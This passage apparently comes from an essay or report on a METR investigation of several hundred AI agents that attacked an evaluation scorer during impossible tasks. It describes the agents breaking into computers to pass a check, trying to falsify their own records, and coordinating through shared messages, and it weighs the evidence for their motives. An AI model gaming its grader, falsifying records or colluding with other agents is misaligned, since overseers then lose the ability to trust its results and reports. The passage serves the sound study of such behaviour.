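As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents expected, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. An observer who assumed they knew this would struggle to explain why they carried on, and might conclude that they enjoyed breaking into computers. Their false belief that the check existed allows a simpler explanation, which is that they attacked because they wanted to pass. If so, they tried to understand the scorer only as a means to passing, and agents who are convinced that only the answer counts should lose interest in it. An experiment could test this by giving agents the same impossible tasks and assuring some of them, but not others, that only the answer counts.

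METR used different evidence from the studies of elicited preferences. It had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted for one another, and about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. In the messages, the agents told one another what they needed and why, rather than answering questions about their motives. The recipients acted on what they were told, so the senders had a reason to be accurate. The messages also show what the agents believed, which nobody could have learned from the attack alone.

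This evidence has weaknesses too. An agent's written reasoning may omit or misdescribe why it acted, and these agents were trying to falsify their own records. Some of their communication was missing from the data. The data was also far too large for people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as "often-unreliable". OpenAI supplied the material and could remove confidential details from the published report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it.

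METR's inference is more secure for the group than for any one agent, because the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack may have had different reasons. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. METR notes that agents sometimes did this when they believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer, so they had little to lose. An agent that took the risk while it still expected to pass would be stronger evidence of concern for the others.
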